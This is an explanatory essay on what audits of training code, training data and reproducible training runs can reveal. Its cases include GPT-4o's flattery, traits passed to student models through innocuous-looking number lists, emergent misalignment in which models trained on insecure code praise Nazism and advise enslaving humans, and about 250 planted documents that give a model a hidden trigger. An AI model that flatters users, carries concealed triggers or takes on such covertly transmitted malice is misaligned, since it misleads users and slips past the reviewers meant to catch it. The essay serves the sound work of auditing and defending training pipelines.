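OpenAI has since called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative, and to consider an extra round of testing with volunteers. It had tested many of the changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. An auditor who approved each code change separately could easily have made the same mistake.

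### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a sillier fault with a similar cause. The company's models had begun putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The usual evaluations and training measurements did not reveal the problem. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked for the word to be included in a check of verbal tics.

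OpenAI eventually traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The rate per response was nearly 80 times as high as in ChatGPT's other responses. Investigators then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for being nerdy gave higher scores to the outputs containing those words.

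The program applied this reward only when the model had been told to be nerdy, which a reader of the code could have confirmed. But mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit transferred, and that reusing the model's outputs as examples for later training can reinforce this kind of habit. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, so it mentioned goblins too, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

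OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. To suppress the habit in Codex, its coding tool, it also added an instruction about goblins to the text that GPT-5.5 receives there. That instruction is the only reason a search of Codex's files now finds the word.

### Certigrad: proving that a gradient is right

The 2019 bug was relatively easy to notice because its effect was extreme. Many errors in training code only make a model learn a little worse, and a developer may blame noisy data or a poor design. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) proposed proving that such errors are absent. They built a training system called Certigrad in Lean, a language for writing programs, theorems and proofs. Lean uses a small checking program to verify every step of a proof.

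Their introductory example is the function softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ). A programmer who needs its derivative writes 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean applies the rules of calculus and leaves the programmer to prove that

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

which is false for almost every x. The right-hand side is the correct derivative, so the failed proof also supplies the repair. A unit test might well have missed this, because at x = 0, an obvious value to try, both sides equal ½.

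Certigrad handles calculations in which some steps draw random numbers. The gradient from a single run then depends partly on chance, and Selsam and colleagues prove that it is right on average:

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the calculation, θ is its weights, and X is the set of values that one run produces. bprop is the program's backpropagation routine, which works backwards from the cost to the weights. E means the average over the random draws. The right-hand side is the true gradient of the average cost.

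The theorem assumes that the calculation is well formed, that the necessary derivatives and integrals exist, and that the order of differentiating and averaging can be swapped. Selsam and colleagues initially left out some of these assumptions and discovered them when they couldn't complete the proof. Their proof work also exposed two errors in a short piece of code that stored intermediate results to save time.

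The assumptions behind a proof also need checking. Selsam and colleagues took the standard facts of calculus as axioms instead of proving them, and they point out how dangerous a careless axiom can be. If x/x = 1 were an axiom for every x, including zero, then 0 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1, and Lean would then accept a proof of any statement.

The proofs add no computation when the program runs, because Lean checks them beforehand. Certigrad trained a small image model as well as Google's TensorFlow did and took 7% longer for each pass through the data. But Selsam and colleagues got this speed by using Eigen, a library they had not verified, for the matrix arithmetic. They also replaced the exact real numbers in the theorem with the rounded numbers computers use, which they acknowledge technically invalidates the guarantee.

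### TorchLean and its theorem about backpropagation

The most developed system of this kind is TorchLean. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, modelled it on PyTorch, so that someone who knows the popular library can define and train a network in Lean in much the same way. It represents a network as a graph whose nodes are basic operations, such as multiplying by a grid of weights. Its central theorem is:

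backprop(G, x, s) = (DG(x))ᵀ s

G is the graph and x contains all its inputs, including the weights. DG(x) is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input, and the raised T swaps its rows and columns. s contains a coefficient for each output. In training, the only output is the loss and s is 1, so the right-hand side is the gradient.

Karpathy's example from microgpt, L = a × b + a with a = 2 and b = 3, is a graph of this kind. The table DG(x) has the single row (4, 2), and the theorem guarantees that the program returns 4 for a and 2 for b. A program that overwrote the gradient from one of a's two paths with the other, instead of adding them, would return 3 or 1 for a.

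George and colleagues prove the result once for all supported graphs. They first show, without calculus, that following a small change forwards through the graph gives the same answer as multiplying the change by the numbers passed back from the loss. If a goes up by 0.001 and b by 0.002, the forward calculation gives an increase in L of 0.003 + 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.008, and the backward one gives 4 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.002 = 0.008. They then prove that each basic operation's rule agrees with the true derivative, which links this equality to ordinary calculus.

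The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The graph has no loops, and the sizes of all its arrays match.
- Every operation in it has a correct rule for its own derivative.
- The arithmetic is exact, with no rounding.

The function microgpt uses to replace negative numbers with zero has a corner at zero, and therefore no derivative there. For such operations, George and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that excludes those points. The program still returns a fixed value at a corner, but they do not claim that this value is a derivative.

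The proofs cover many parts of a modern language model, including softmax, attention and some transformer layers. They do not yet cover a full GPT, or the blocks in which attention is limited to earlier text. TorchLean can train a GPT-style model, but this theorem does not cover the model's whole gradient.

### The program in the proof and the program on the chip

Even with full coverage, the program a developer runs to train a large model would differ from the one in the proof. Graphics chips (GPUs) do the heavy arithmetic by running kernels, which are small specialised programs written in other languages. TorchLean can call these kernels, but Lean can't inspect their code. George and colleagues specify what each kernel should compute and assume that it does so, an assumption developers can test.

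| Part of the system | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation with exact numbers | A proof, for the supported operations |
| Translation of a model into a graph | A proof for a simple class of programs, but not for every model |
| A model of 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean | A proof that its basic operations round correctly, barring overflow and invalid results |
| The arithmetic of the actual chip | An assumption |
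| GPU kernels and manufacturers' libraries | Tests and assumptions |
| Bounds and certificates from outside programs | Lean's own check of each one before it counts as proved |

Staying inside Lean is possible but very slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's model of 32-bit arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long.

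Rounding can also break a program that is correct on paper. Suppose a network has to calculate log(e⁸⁹ + 1). The answer is almost exactly 89, but e⁸⁹ is about 4.5 × 10³⁸, which exceeds the largest finite 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The computer records infinity and the result is useless. Programmers avoid this by rewriting the formula as 89 + log(1 + e⁻⁸⁹). The two formulas are identical with exact numbers, so a proof about real numbers applies equally to the safe program and the broken one.

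The gap between the model that people analyse and the model that they run has other causes too. Verification tools usually work on an exported copy of a network. Some exporters make this copy by recording the operations in a single run, so it may lack branches that the network takes on other inputs. George and colleagues warn about conventions that programs apply silently. For example, a program may need to add one correction per class to a table of scores with a row for each example and a column for each class. If there are as many examples as classes, the program can mistakenly add one correction to each row instead of each column and still produce a table of the right size. TorchLean makes the programmer spell out such an operation, and it uses one graph for training, differentiation and verification, so no separate export is needed. The same gap affects proofs about finished weights,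 as in the aircraft collision-avoidance network.

### The same theorem for a good and a bad reward

Even if someone closed all these gaps, down to the chip, a proof of the theorem about backpropagation would not have caught the 2019 bug, because the theorem would have held despite the bug.

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning generates a continuation y, calculates its reward R, and then takes a step to reduce the loss

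−R × log π(y | x)

while treating R as a fixed number. (Ziegler and colleagues used a more elaborate version.) In the unit test above, R should have been 1.8. The gradient is then −1.8 times the gradient of log π, and a step downhill makes the continuation more likely. The bug changes R to −2.2, so the gradient becomes +2.2 times that of log π, and the same step makes the continuation less likely. Both gradients are exactly right for the loss that the program was given. The theorem's conditions concern the operations and the sizes of the arrays, and changing the value or the sign of a constant affects neither.

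A stronger theorem could include the objective, so that a proof would fail if the program maximised anything other than the specified mix of reward and penalty. That would catch the sign error but not GPT-4o's flattery, because the specification would have included the thumbs-up signal at its new weight, and the program would have satisfied it. To prove that the trained model doesn't flatter people, someone would need a mathematical definition of flattery and a proof about the model's weights.

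### What European regulators can read

Article 74 of the European Union's AI Act lets national market surveillance authorities demand the source code of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They can do so only if they need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have already tried tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient. They must keep what they learn confidential.

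A different rule applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when information from the provider is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code", and can fine a provider that refuses. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

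The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for more than source code, including the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They can have the provider switch off logging that would record what they do. They may also appoint outside experts. The Commission must assess these experts' independence, including by reviewing their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

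An official with the code from the night of the 2019 run could have found the reversed sign, or run a test that exposed it. In GPT-4o's training code, they would presumably have found the new thumbs-up signal and its weight. That would have been a good reason to ask OpenAI whether it had tested for flattery, but they could not have learned from the code how much the model would flatter users. They would have had even less warning from the code behind the Nerdy personality, since nobody had deliberately rewarded mentions of goblins.

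OpenAI found the goblins by comparing outputs saved during training with the scores they had received. The regulation doesn't name saved outputs, training data or reward models, but its list is open-ended and allows the Commission to request every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Officials could therefore ask for the same records that OpenAI's investigators used.

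## Number lists that pass on a preference: what inspecting the training data misses

Anyone can find goblins in saved outputs by searching for the word. An auditor who inspects the training data, however, can read every example and still find nothing connected with the behaviour the data causes. The data is still the natural thing to inspect after the outputs, because training code is much the same whatever a model learns.

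Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a language model can start naming owls as its favourite animal after training on lists of numbers. Their later article in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), gives the full experimental design and a proof that partly explains the effect.

### Owls from 10,000 lists of numbers

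Cloud and colleagues used two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They gave one copy, the teacher, a system prompt telling it that it loved owls and thought about them all the time, then asked it 30,000 times to continue a list of numbers. A filter discarded every answer that wasn't a properly formatted list, which left only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. (Across the different teachers in the study, this removed 23% to 38% of the answers.) The researchers then trained the other copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, chosen at random. The student never saw the prompt about owls.

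They then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. GPT-4.1 nano had answered "owl" 12% of the time before this training, and the student did so more than 60% of the time. They got similar results with the other four animals and five trees they tried.

Training on numbers does not have this effect by itself. Students trained on lists from a teacher without a special prompt showed no comparable shift. Lists from teachers with a different favourite animal didn't raise the rate at which students chose the target animal, and often lowered it.

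At ten seconds per list, a person could read all 10,000 in about 28 hours, but it probably wouldn't help. Cloud and colleagues inspected the most frequent outputs by hand. They also asked a language model to identify the trait from the data, and its guesses were no better than chance. When they put the lists into the student's prompt instead of training on them, the student's answers stayed the same. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría ran a replication with open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick the panda list about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

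The same method can transmit much worse traits. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a version of GPT-4.1 that gave malicious answers to ordinary questions as the teacher. They filtered its lists as before and also removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4.1 and under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. The test questions raised this rate somewhat because each ended with a request for about nine words, one per line, which made it resemble the training prompts.

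The rate was about 8% for worked solutions to school maths problems. For this dataset, the filter had removed every wrong answer and every solution that another model flagged as suspicious, which together made up 56% of the teacher's output.

### One small step from the same weights

The proof concerns a teacher and a student that start with identical weights. The teacher takes one small training step towards some trait, which moves its weights by εd. Here d is the direction that lowers the teacher's loss, and ε is a small number. For an input x, the two models' outputs now differ by about

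f_teacher(x) − f_student(x) ≈ ε (∇f(x) · d)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

The student then takes a step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. This moves its weights in the direction

s = 2ε (∇f(x) · d) ∇f(x)

Multiplying s by d shows whether the student is moving the same way as the teacher did:

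s · d = 2ε (∇f(x) · d)²

A square is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher's trait. Unless the product is exactly zero, a small enough step also lowers the teacher's loss. The calculation doesn't depend on what x is about, so x can be a list of numbers even if the teacher's loss concerns owls. Cloud and colleagues prove this result for networks with many outputs, for averages over many inputs, and for the loss that language models use.

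The two-weight network for journey times gives a small example. Training on a journey of 2 kilometres and 1 light, which took 3 minutes, moved its weights from 0.5 and −0.3 to 0.96 and −0.07. This trained network is the teacher. A student with the original weights is trained on the teacher's answer for an imaginary trip of 1 kilometre with no lights, which is 0.96 minutes. With the same step size as before, the student's first weight rises to 0.546. Its estimate for the real journey rises from 0.7 to 0.792 minutes, closer to the actual 3 minutes, although it was not trained on that journey.

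A student with different starting weights has no such guarantee. If its weights are 1.2 and 0.4, it estimates the real journey at 2.8 minutes. Copying the same answer from the teacher changes the estimate to 2.752 minutes, which is further from the truth.

The theorem covers one tiny step on the teacher's complete outputs, while the students in the experiments took many steps on filtered samples. The theorem makes some shift towards owls unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why the rate rose as much as it did, from 12% to 60%.

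### How much depends on the starting model

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which transmitted preferences to each other. According to an OpenAI developer, both began from the same initial weights. If shared initial weights were necessary for the effect, an auditor could dismiss the risk whenever a developer used another company's model to write training data.

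In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with the small open models Pythia and OLMo. They counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than any student in the control group.

| What the teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
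| Initial weights, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training text, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither, though both were Pythia models | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, with one Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect is much weaker between different models, but it isn't due to chance. In the fourth row, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 586. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text, so a developer might see less of the effect in practice.

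Tang and colleagues also found that a published set of Pythia models, supposedly trained from different initial weights, had not been initialized with different seeds, so they had to train two new models for the comparison. Someone who relied on the label would have been wrong about what the models shared.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift that the owl-style prompt causes in the teacher's internal activity. Training on the teacher's numbers produced a similar shift in the student, and undoing it removed more than half of the student's preference. For some animals, such as raccoons and frogs, adding the shift directly to the original model did not change its favourite animal, and students did not learn those preferences from numbers either. This gives a way to predict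 which traits will transfer, but it requires experiments on the model that wrote the data.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. LoRA is a cheap form of training that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect while training all the weights, so the title is an overstatement.

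The sensitivity to prompts that Nief and colleagues found is more worrying for an auditor, because a test with the wrong prompt can miss the preference. They trained one student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With that prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. With a prompt that correctly identified it as Qwen, 0.9% did.

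The effect also varies from model to model, for unknown reasons. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, training on number lists raised the rate at which a Qwen model gave Donald Trump as its favourite politician from about 0.06% to 78%, while the European model Ministral hardly changed for any trait.

### Insecure code and unrelated malice

Even when reviewers can see the flaw in a dataset, they may not be able to tell how it will affect the model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the answer didn't mention. A competent reviewer would have expected the model to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time. But it also recommended enslaving humans, praised Nazi ideology and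 gave dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

To measure it, they repeatedly asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked four open models the same questions after training them on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice in one field at a time.

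| Model | Flawed training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical, legal or security advice | 22.9% to 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Medical, legal or security advice | 20.7% to 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Medical, legal or security advice | 16.7% to 27.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Medical, legal or security advice | 25.4% to 35.0% |

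When Vetter and colleagues trained the same four models on good advice, none gave misaligned answers more than 0.42% of the time. The test was crude, with eight questions and an automatic judge, and the exact percentages would probably change with other questions. But the gap between the models trained on good advice and those trained on bad advice is too large for the test's crudeness to explain.

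In one control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code, for example to teach a security class. Training on this version did not cause broad misalignment. A scanner that looked for security holes would have found the same ones in both datasets, which should worry anyone who reviews data by looking for bad content. Betley and colleagues think the results differed because of the intent that the answers imply, since giving someone a security hole they asked for does not betray them.

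A related explanation is that models learn many characters from the text they read in pretraining, including villains, and that training on bad examples makes them act like one of these villains. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that could make the model more misaligned. The pretraining documents that activated this "toxic persona" most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter and colleagues tested 126 candidate patterns in their four models, and 25 of them caused misaligned answers when added to a well-behaved model. The strongest made 62% of answers misaligned, well above the rate from training on bad advice. Suppressing some of the patterns in misaligned models reduced the rate to around 1%.

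If villains in the pretraining text are the source, it might be possible to find the dangerous documents and remove them. Vetter and colleagues tried to find them. The training data for their four models is not public, so they searched a million web documents from Dolma 3, an open dataset, for text that activated the harmful patterns. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and a lot of sarcastic blogging. But training on up to 1,000 of these documents, converted into questions and answers, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent.

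Vetter and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these raised the rate to as much as 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for the same model when the new text was based on random documents. So both the subject matter and the form of the text contribute, but they can't yet say whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style matters.

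How broadly the misalignment spreads depends on the model as well as the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the bad training partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, so someone with only the dataset can't make that prediction.

### Searching the data and tracing an output

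Reading the training data is still useful. A reviewer of the 6,000 coding examples would have rejected them for their security holes, without having to foresee that they would cause broad misalignment. A small share of insecure examples may not matter much in this case, since Betley and colleagues cite a finding that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to cause that misalignment.

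Removing text from the training data can also have a more lasting effect than training a model to refuse. A little further training can often undo the refusal, because the model still has the underlying ability. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) cite filtering as one of the few measures that have resisted such tampering.

Fully open datasets allow outsiders to do this work. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes a model's answer and finds word-for-word matches among trillions of tokens of training text within seconds. The matches can show that a model copied a paragraph, or where it probably got a false date. They would not explain the student's preference for owls, because a search for its answer would find pages about owls that GPT-4.1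 nano saw in pretraining, if OpenAI published them, but not the number lists.

Spot checks can also miss planted documents. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that about 250 of them could give a model a hidden trigger, almost regardless of the model's size. If those 250 were in a dataset of a billion documents, a random sample of a million would contain 0.25 of them on average.

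### Estimating which examples mattered

Data attribution asks how a model would change if an example had not been in its training data. The direct way to find out is to remove the example and train again, which for 10,000 lists means 10,000 more training runs. Researchers therefore usually estimate the answer from gradients:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q)

Here z is a training example, and q is a question and the answer being investigated, such as "dog" for a favourite animal. ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the gradients of the loss on each. If they point the same way, a training step that fits the number list also makes "dog" more likely. H measures how the gradients change as the weights change, and its inverse corrects for the loss curving much more sharply in some directions than in others. For a model with 3 billion weights, H would have 9 × 10¹⁸ entries, so any practical method has to approximate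 it.

Attribution can identify training examples that don't resemble the behaviour they contribute to, so it should be well suited to number lists. Weckbecker and colleagues tried it on three open models with three animals each. They ranked the data with several methods, trained new students on the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked parts, and asked each student 200 times for its favourite animal.

The approach worked best for a Qwen model and dogs, where the top 10% of tokens, ranked by an approximation called EK-FAC, had the same effect as the full dataset. For elephants, the same model and method separated the data much less clearly. Ranking whole lists was less reliable than ranking tokens. For three of the nine combinations of model and animal, EK-FAC's ranking of lists was statistically no better than a random one. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

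A different method usually did better. It picks out "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different digits. Finding them requires comparing several such teachers, and an auditor who has only the finished dataset can't do that.

EK-FAC has a similar problem, because its formula needs a q that specifies which trait to look for. Weckbecker and colleagues already knew to look for a preference for dogs. An auditor with an unfamiliar dataset would have to guess the trait, and could run the calculation for every animal without thinking to try politicians. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents an unsupervised method, STIFLE, that identified and blocked transferred traits without harming the student's performance on its task. Its tests used datasets that the researchers had made by giving a Qwen model a system prompt,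 so its performance on traits that nobody introduced deliberately is still unknown.

### Which claims a data review supports

A data review can settle claims about the dataset itself, for example that every entry is a list of numbers, that a certain book is absent, or that a filter removed what its specification required. The last is an implementation claim, and it was true of the owl data.

A provenance claim requires both the dataset and proof that the developer used this data and no other. The Open-1B project set out to make that proof possible.

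Data review gives the weakest support to claims about a model's behaviour. If reviewers find insecure code, they have good reason to reject the dataset or test the model more widely, but finding nothing is poor evidence that the model will behave well. Even a perfect understanding of the data would leave some uncertainty, because two training runs on the same data can produce models that fail on different questions.

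An auditor may learn more about machine-written data by finding out which model wrote it than by reading it. The owl lists look harmless, but the preference is visible in the system prompt of the model that wrote them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that even faithful paraphrases of ordinary text could raise a student's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points, and suggests keeping records of where data came from and testing the model that generated it. This is sensible advice, but testing the teacher can also mislead. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that stated a love of bears at the beginning, and others on documents that stated it at the end. Both groups were about equally fond of bears when asked, but the first group passed on much less of the preference to their students.

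## Open-1B: a training run that anyone can recompute bit for bit

Publishing a model's code, dataset and weights doesn't prove that the developer trained it on that data and nothing else. Anyone who reruns the code will normally get slightly different weights, and can't tell whether the difference comes from rounding or from a few hundred documents that the developer trained on but didn't publish.

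In September 2026, the company Gensyn released a language model whose training can be checked without doubt about rounding. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which an outsider can repeat any step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same bits. Gensyn also has a business reason for this work. It runs a market for computing power, and Gensyn's *Verde* presents reproducible arithmetic as part of the company's method for checking suppliers it doesn't trust.

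### Why the same code gives different weights

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation. Open-1B stores its weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, which has room only for even numbers between 256 and 512. The number 257 lies halfway between two of these, and the usual rule rounds it to 256. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on where the computer starts:

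(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Longer formats have the same problem with larger numbers. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and combines their results in a pattern that suits its design, while a CPU may add the numbers in sequence. Every layer of a network contains such sums, so two machines' results soon differ in the last digits, and each training step builds on the differences from the last.

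PyTorch and similar libraries have a deterministic mode, but it makes a program repeatable only on the same machine. Donaghy and colleagues wanted bitwise reproducibility, which means identical bits on different kinds of hardware. Gensyn's arithmetic library, RepOps, does this by adding numbers in the same order on every chip, even when a different order would be faster.

Many chips can also calculate a × b + c in a single "fused" instruction that rounds once, instead of rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 + 0.006. The fused instruction rounds the exact answer, 5.6148, to 5.61. A machine that rounds the product first gets 5.61 + 0.006 = 5.616, which rounds to 5.62. Compilers choose between the two methods automatically, so RepOps turns off the fused instruction on every machine. Division can also give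 different results on different machines. A CPU divides by 6 and rounds, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6, so Open-1B's code always multiplies when it takes an average.

Numbers extremely close to zero, called subnormals, have reduced precision and slow the hardware down. Apple's graphics chips replace them with zero, while CPUs and NVIDIA chips normally keep them. RepOps matches the least capable hardware by setting subnormals to zero everywhere.

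A CPU, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip also generate different random numbers from the same seed. On an NVIDIA chip, the numbers can even depend on how the program divides the work. Open-1B calculates the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the number doesn't depend on which processor calculates it or when.

The order of the data also has to stay the same. Ordinary data loaders distribute examples differently when the number of chips changes. Open-1B treats its dataset as a single sequence of passages, whose order depends only on the seed and the lists of data files. With 48 chips, each chip takes every 48th passage. A different number of chips would divide the passages differently, but each step would still use the same ones. Python's built-in hash function was unsuitable for setting this order because its results can change each time the program starts.

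### Replaying one step on one machine

For most of the run, a training step used 1,152 passages of 4,096 tokens, which the 48 chips processed in 288 small batches. To check such a step, an auditor's computer does the following:

1. It loads the weights from before the step, along with the running averages that the optimiser keeps for each weight.
2. It regenerates the 288 batches from the seed and the published data.
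3. It calculates the gradient for one batch after another and adds them up in the cluster's order.
4. It updates the weights.
5. It computes a hash of the result and compares it with the one Gensyn published for that step.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Open-1B's hashes cover the data, the gradients and the optimiser's averages as well as the weights.

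The third item takes the most care. The cluster had six machines, each with eight chips. Each machine added the gradients from its eight chips in numerical order, and the cluster then combined the six machines' totals as ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6). The auditor's program groups the additions the same way, and it writes partial sums to disk so that a small computer doesn't run out of memory.

If auditors confirm the starting weights and all 80,957 steps, the final weights must have come from the published recipe. One person can't realistically check all of this. Based on the speed that Donaghy and colleagues measured on a machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for each of these steps and almost two and a half years for the whole run. The published checkpoints are also 100 steps apart, so to check a step in between, an auditor would have to replay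 every step from the preceding checkpoint. Gensyn plans to have many volunteers check different steps.

### What reproducibility cost

Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens. The run took 29.5 days, including 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems. The engineers restarted from a checkpoint several times and used the hashes to compare the repeated steps with the originals.

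Donaghy and colleagues report that optimised PyTorch is about five times as fast as the reproducible version. On the full cluster, PyTorch processed 1,136,000 tokens a second and the reproducible version 217,500, with neither computing hashes. When the reproducible version computed a hash at every step, as in the released run, its rate fell to 169,400, which makes PyTorch 6.7 times as fast. The hashes took about six seconds per step, and Gensyn expects to remove nearly all of that time by computing them on the graphics chips.

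Gensyn narrowed the gap by using 8-bit integers for much of the arithmetic. Its reproducible BF16 version processed only 129,100 tokens a second. Because the arithmetic was slow and the budget limited, Gensyn trained on a tenth as much text as the Allen Institute used for OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averages 25.4 on standard benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

Making training repeatable only on identical hardware adds much less overhead. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Much of Open-1B's overhead therefore seems to come from letting people check it on a laptop.

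### What a matching hash proves

A complete replay would prove the provenance claim about as firmly as possible. It would also reveal false labels like the one on the Pythia models' seeds.

Matching hashes do not show that the code is right. During development, Gensyn's engineers noticed the gradients slowly growing. They traced this to a fault in their own attention code, which returned zero for part of the gradient, and fixed it before the released run. Anyone replaying the faulty version with the same code would have got matching hashes, because the replay would have reproduced the zeros.

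Donaghy and colleagues overstate what an audit shows about a model's behaviour. They accept that an audit doesn't remove biases, but write that it lets an auditor "be absolutely certain which biases may be present". If Cloud and colleagues had trained their owl-loving student model with Gensyn's software, an auditor could have replayed every step, matched every hash and read all 10,000 lists of numbers without discovering the model's preference for owls. Open-1B's dataset has 332 million documents, which would take 105 years to read at ten seconds each. A replay also starts from web text that had already passed through other groups' quality filters, so it doesn't repeat the filtering.

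The auditor can be certain that any bias came from the published data, code and seed. Someone who finds a bias later can therefore rule out secret data, and can rerun part of the training without the suspicious documents, knowing that rounding didn't cause any difference in the weights.

Their other claim, that replay can expose hidden triggers planted with undisclosed data, holds up much better, provided that somebody replays the right step. If auditors check a random 1% of steps, the probability that they catch at least one of k false steps is about

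1 − 0.99ᵏ

or 92% for 250 false steps, but only 1% for a single one. One may be enough, because a trainer could edit the weights directly at that point. It could also hold all 250 of the planted documents that gave models a hidden trigger in the 2025 experiments, though they might work less well bunched together. Partial coverage is therefore much weaker evidence than the phrase "fully auditable" suggests.

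### Reproducible builds and Thompson's compiler

Ordinary software has a similar problem. Most people don't compile programs themselves, so they have to trust that the file they download came from the published source code. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes reproducible builds, which projects such as Debian have worked on for over a decade. Anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets an identical file, so an outsider can detect tampering with the official build server. Hatta proposes the same standard for AI.

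Matching files don't show that a program is sound if everyone built it with tools that share the same flaw. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that inserts a secret password into the login program. The compiler also detects when it is compiling its own source code and adds both tricks to the new version. Its author can then delete the tricks from the source. Everyone who compiles the clean source with the corrupted compiler gets the same corrupted program, so their files match and a reproducible-build check finds no problem.

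RepOps poses the same risk as Thompson's compiler, because Gensyn's cluster and the auditor's computer both use it. An error in the library, deliberate or not, would give both the same wrong answer. Running the audit on NVIDIA, Apple and Intel hardware protects against a corrupted chip, but not against an error in RepOps. According to Donaghy and colleagues, the library is proprietary, which limits how far outsiders can inspect it or build on it.

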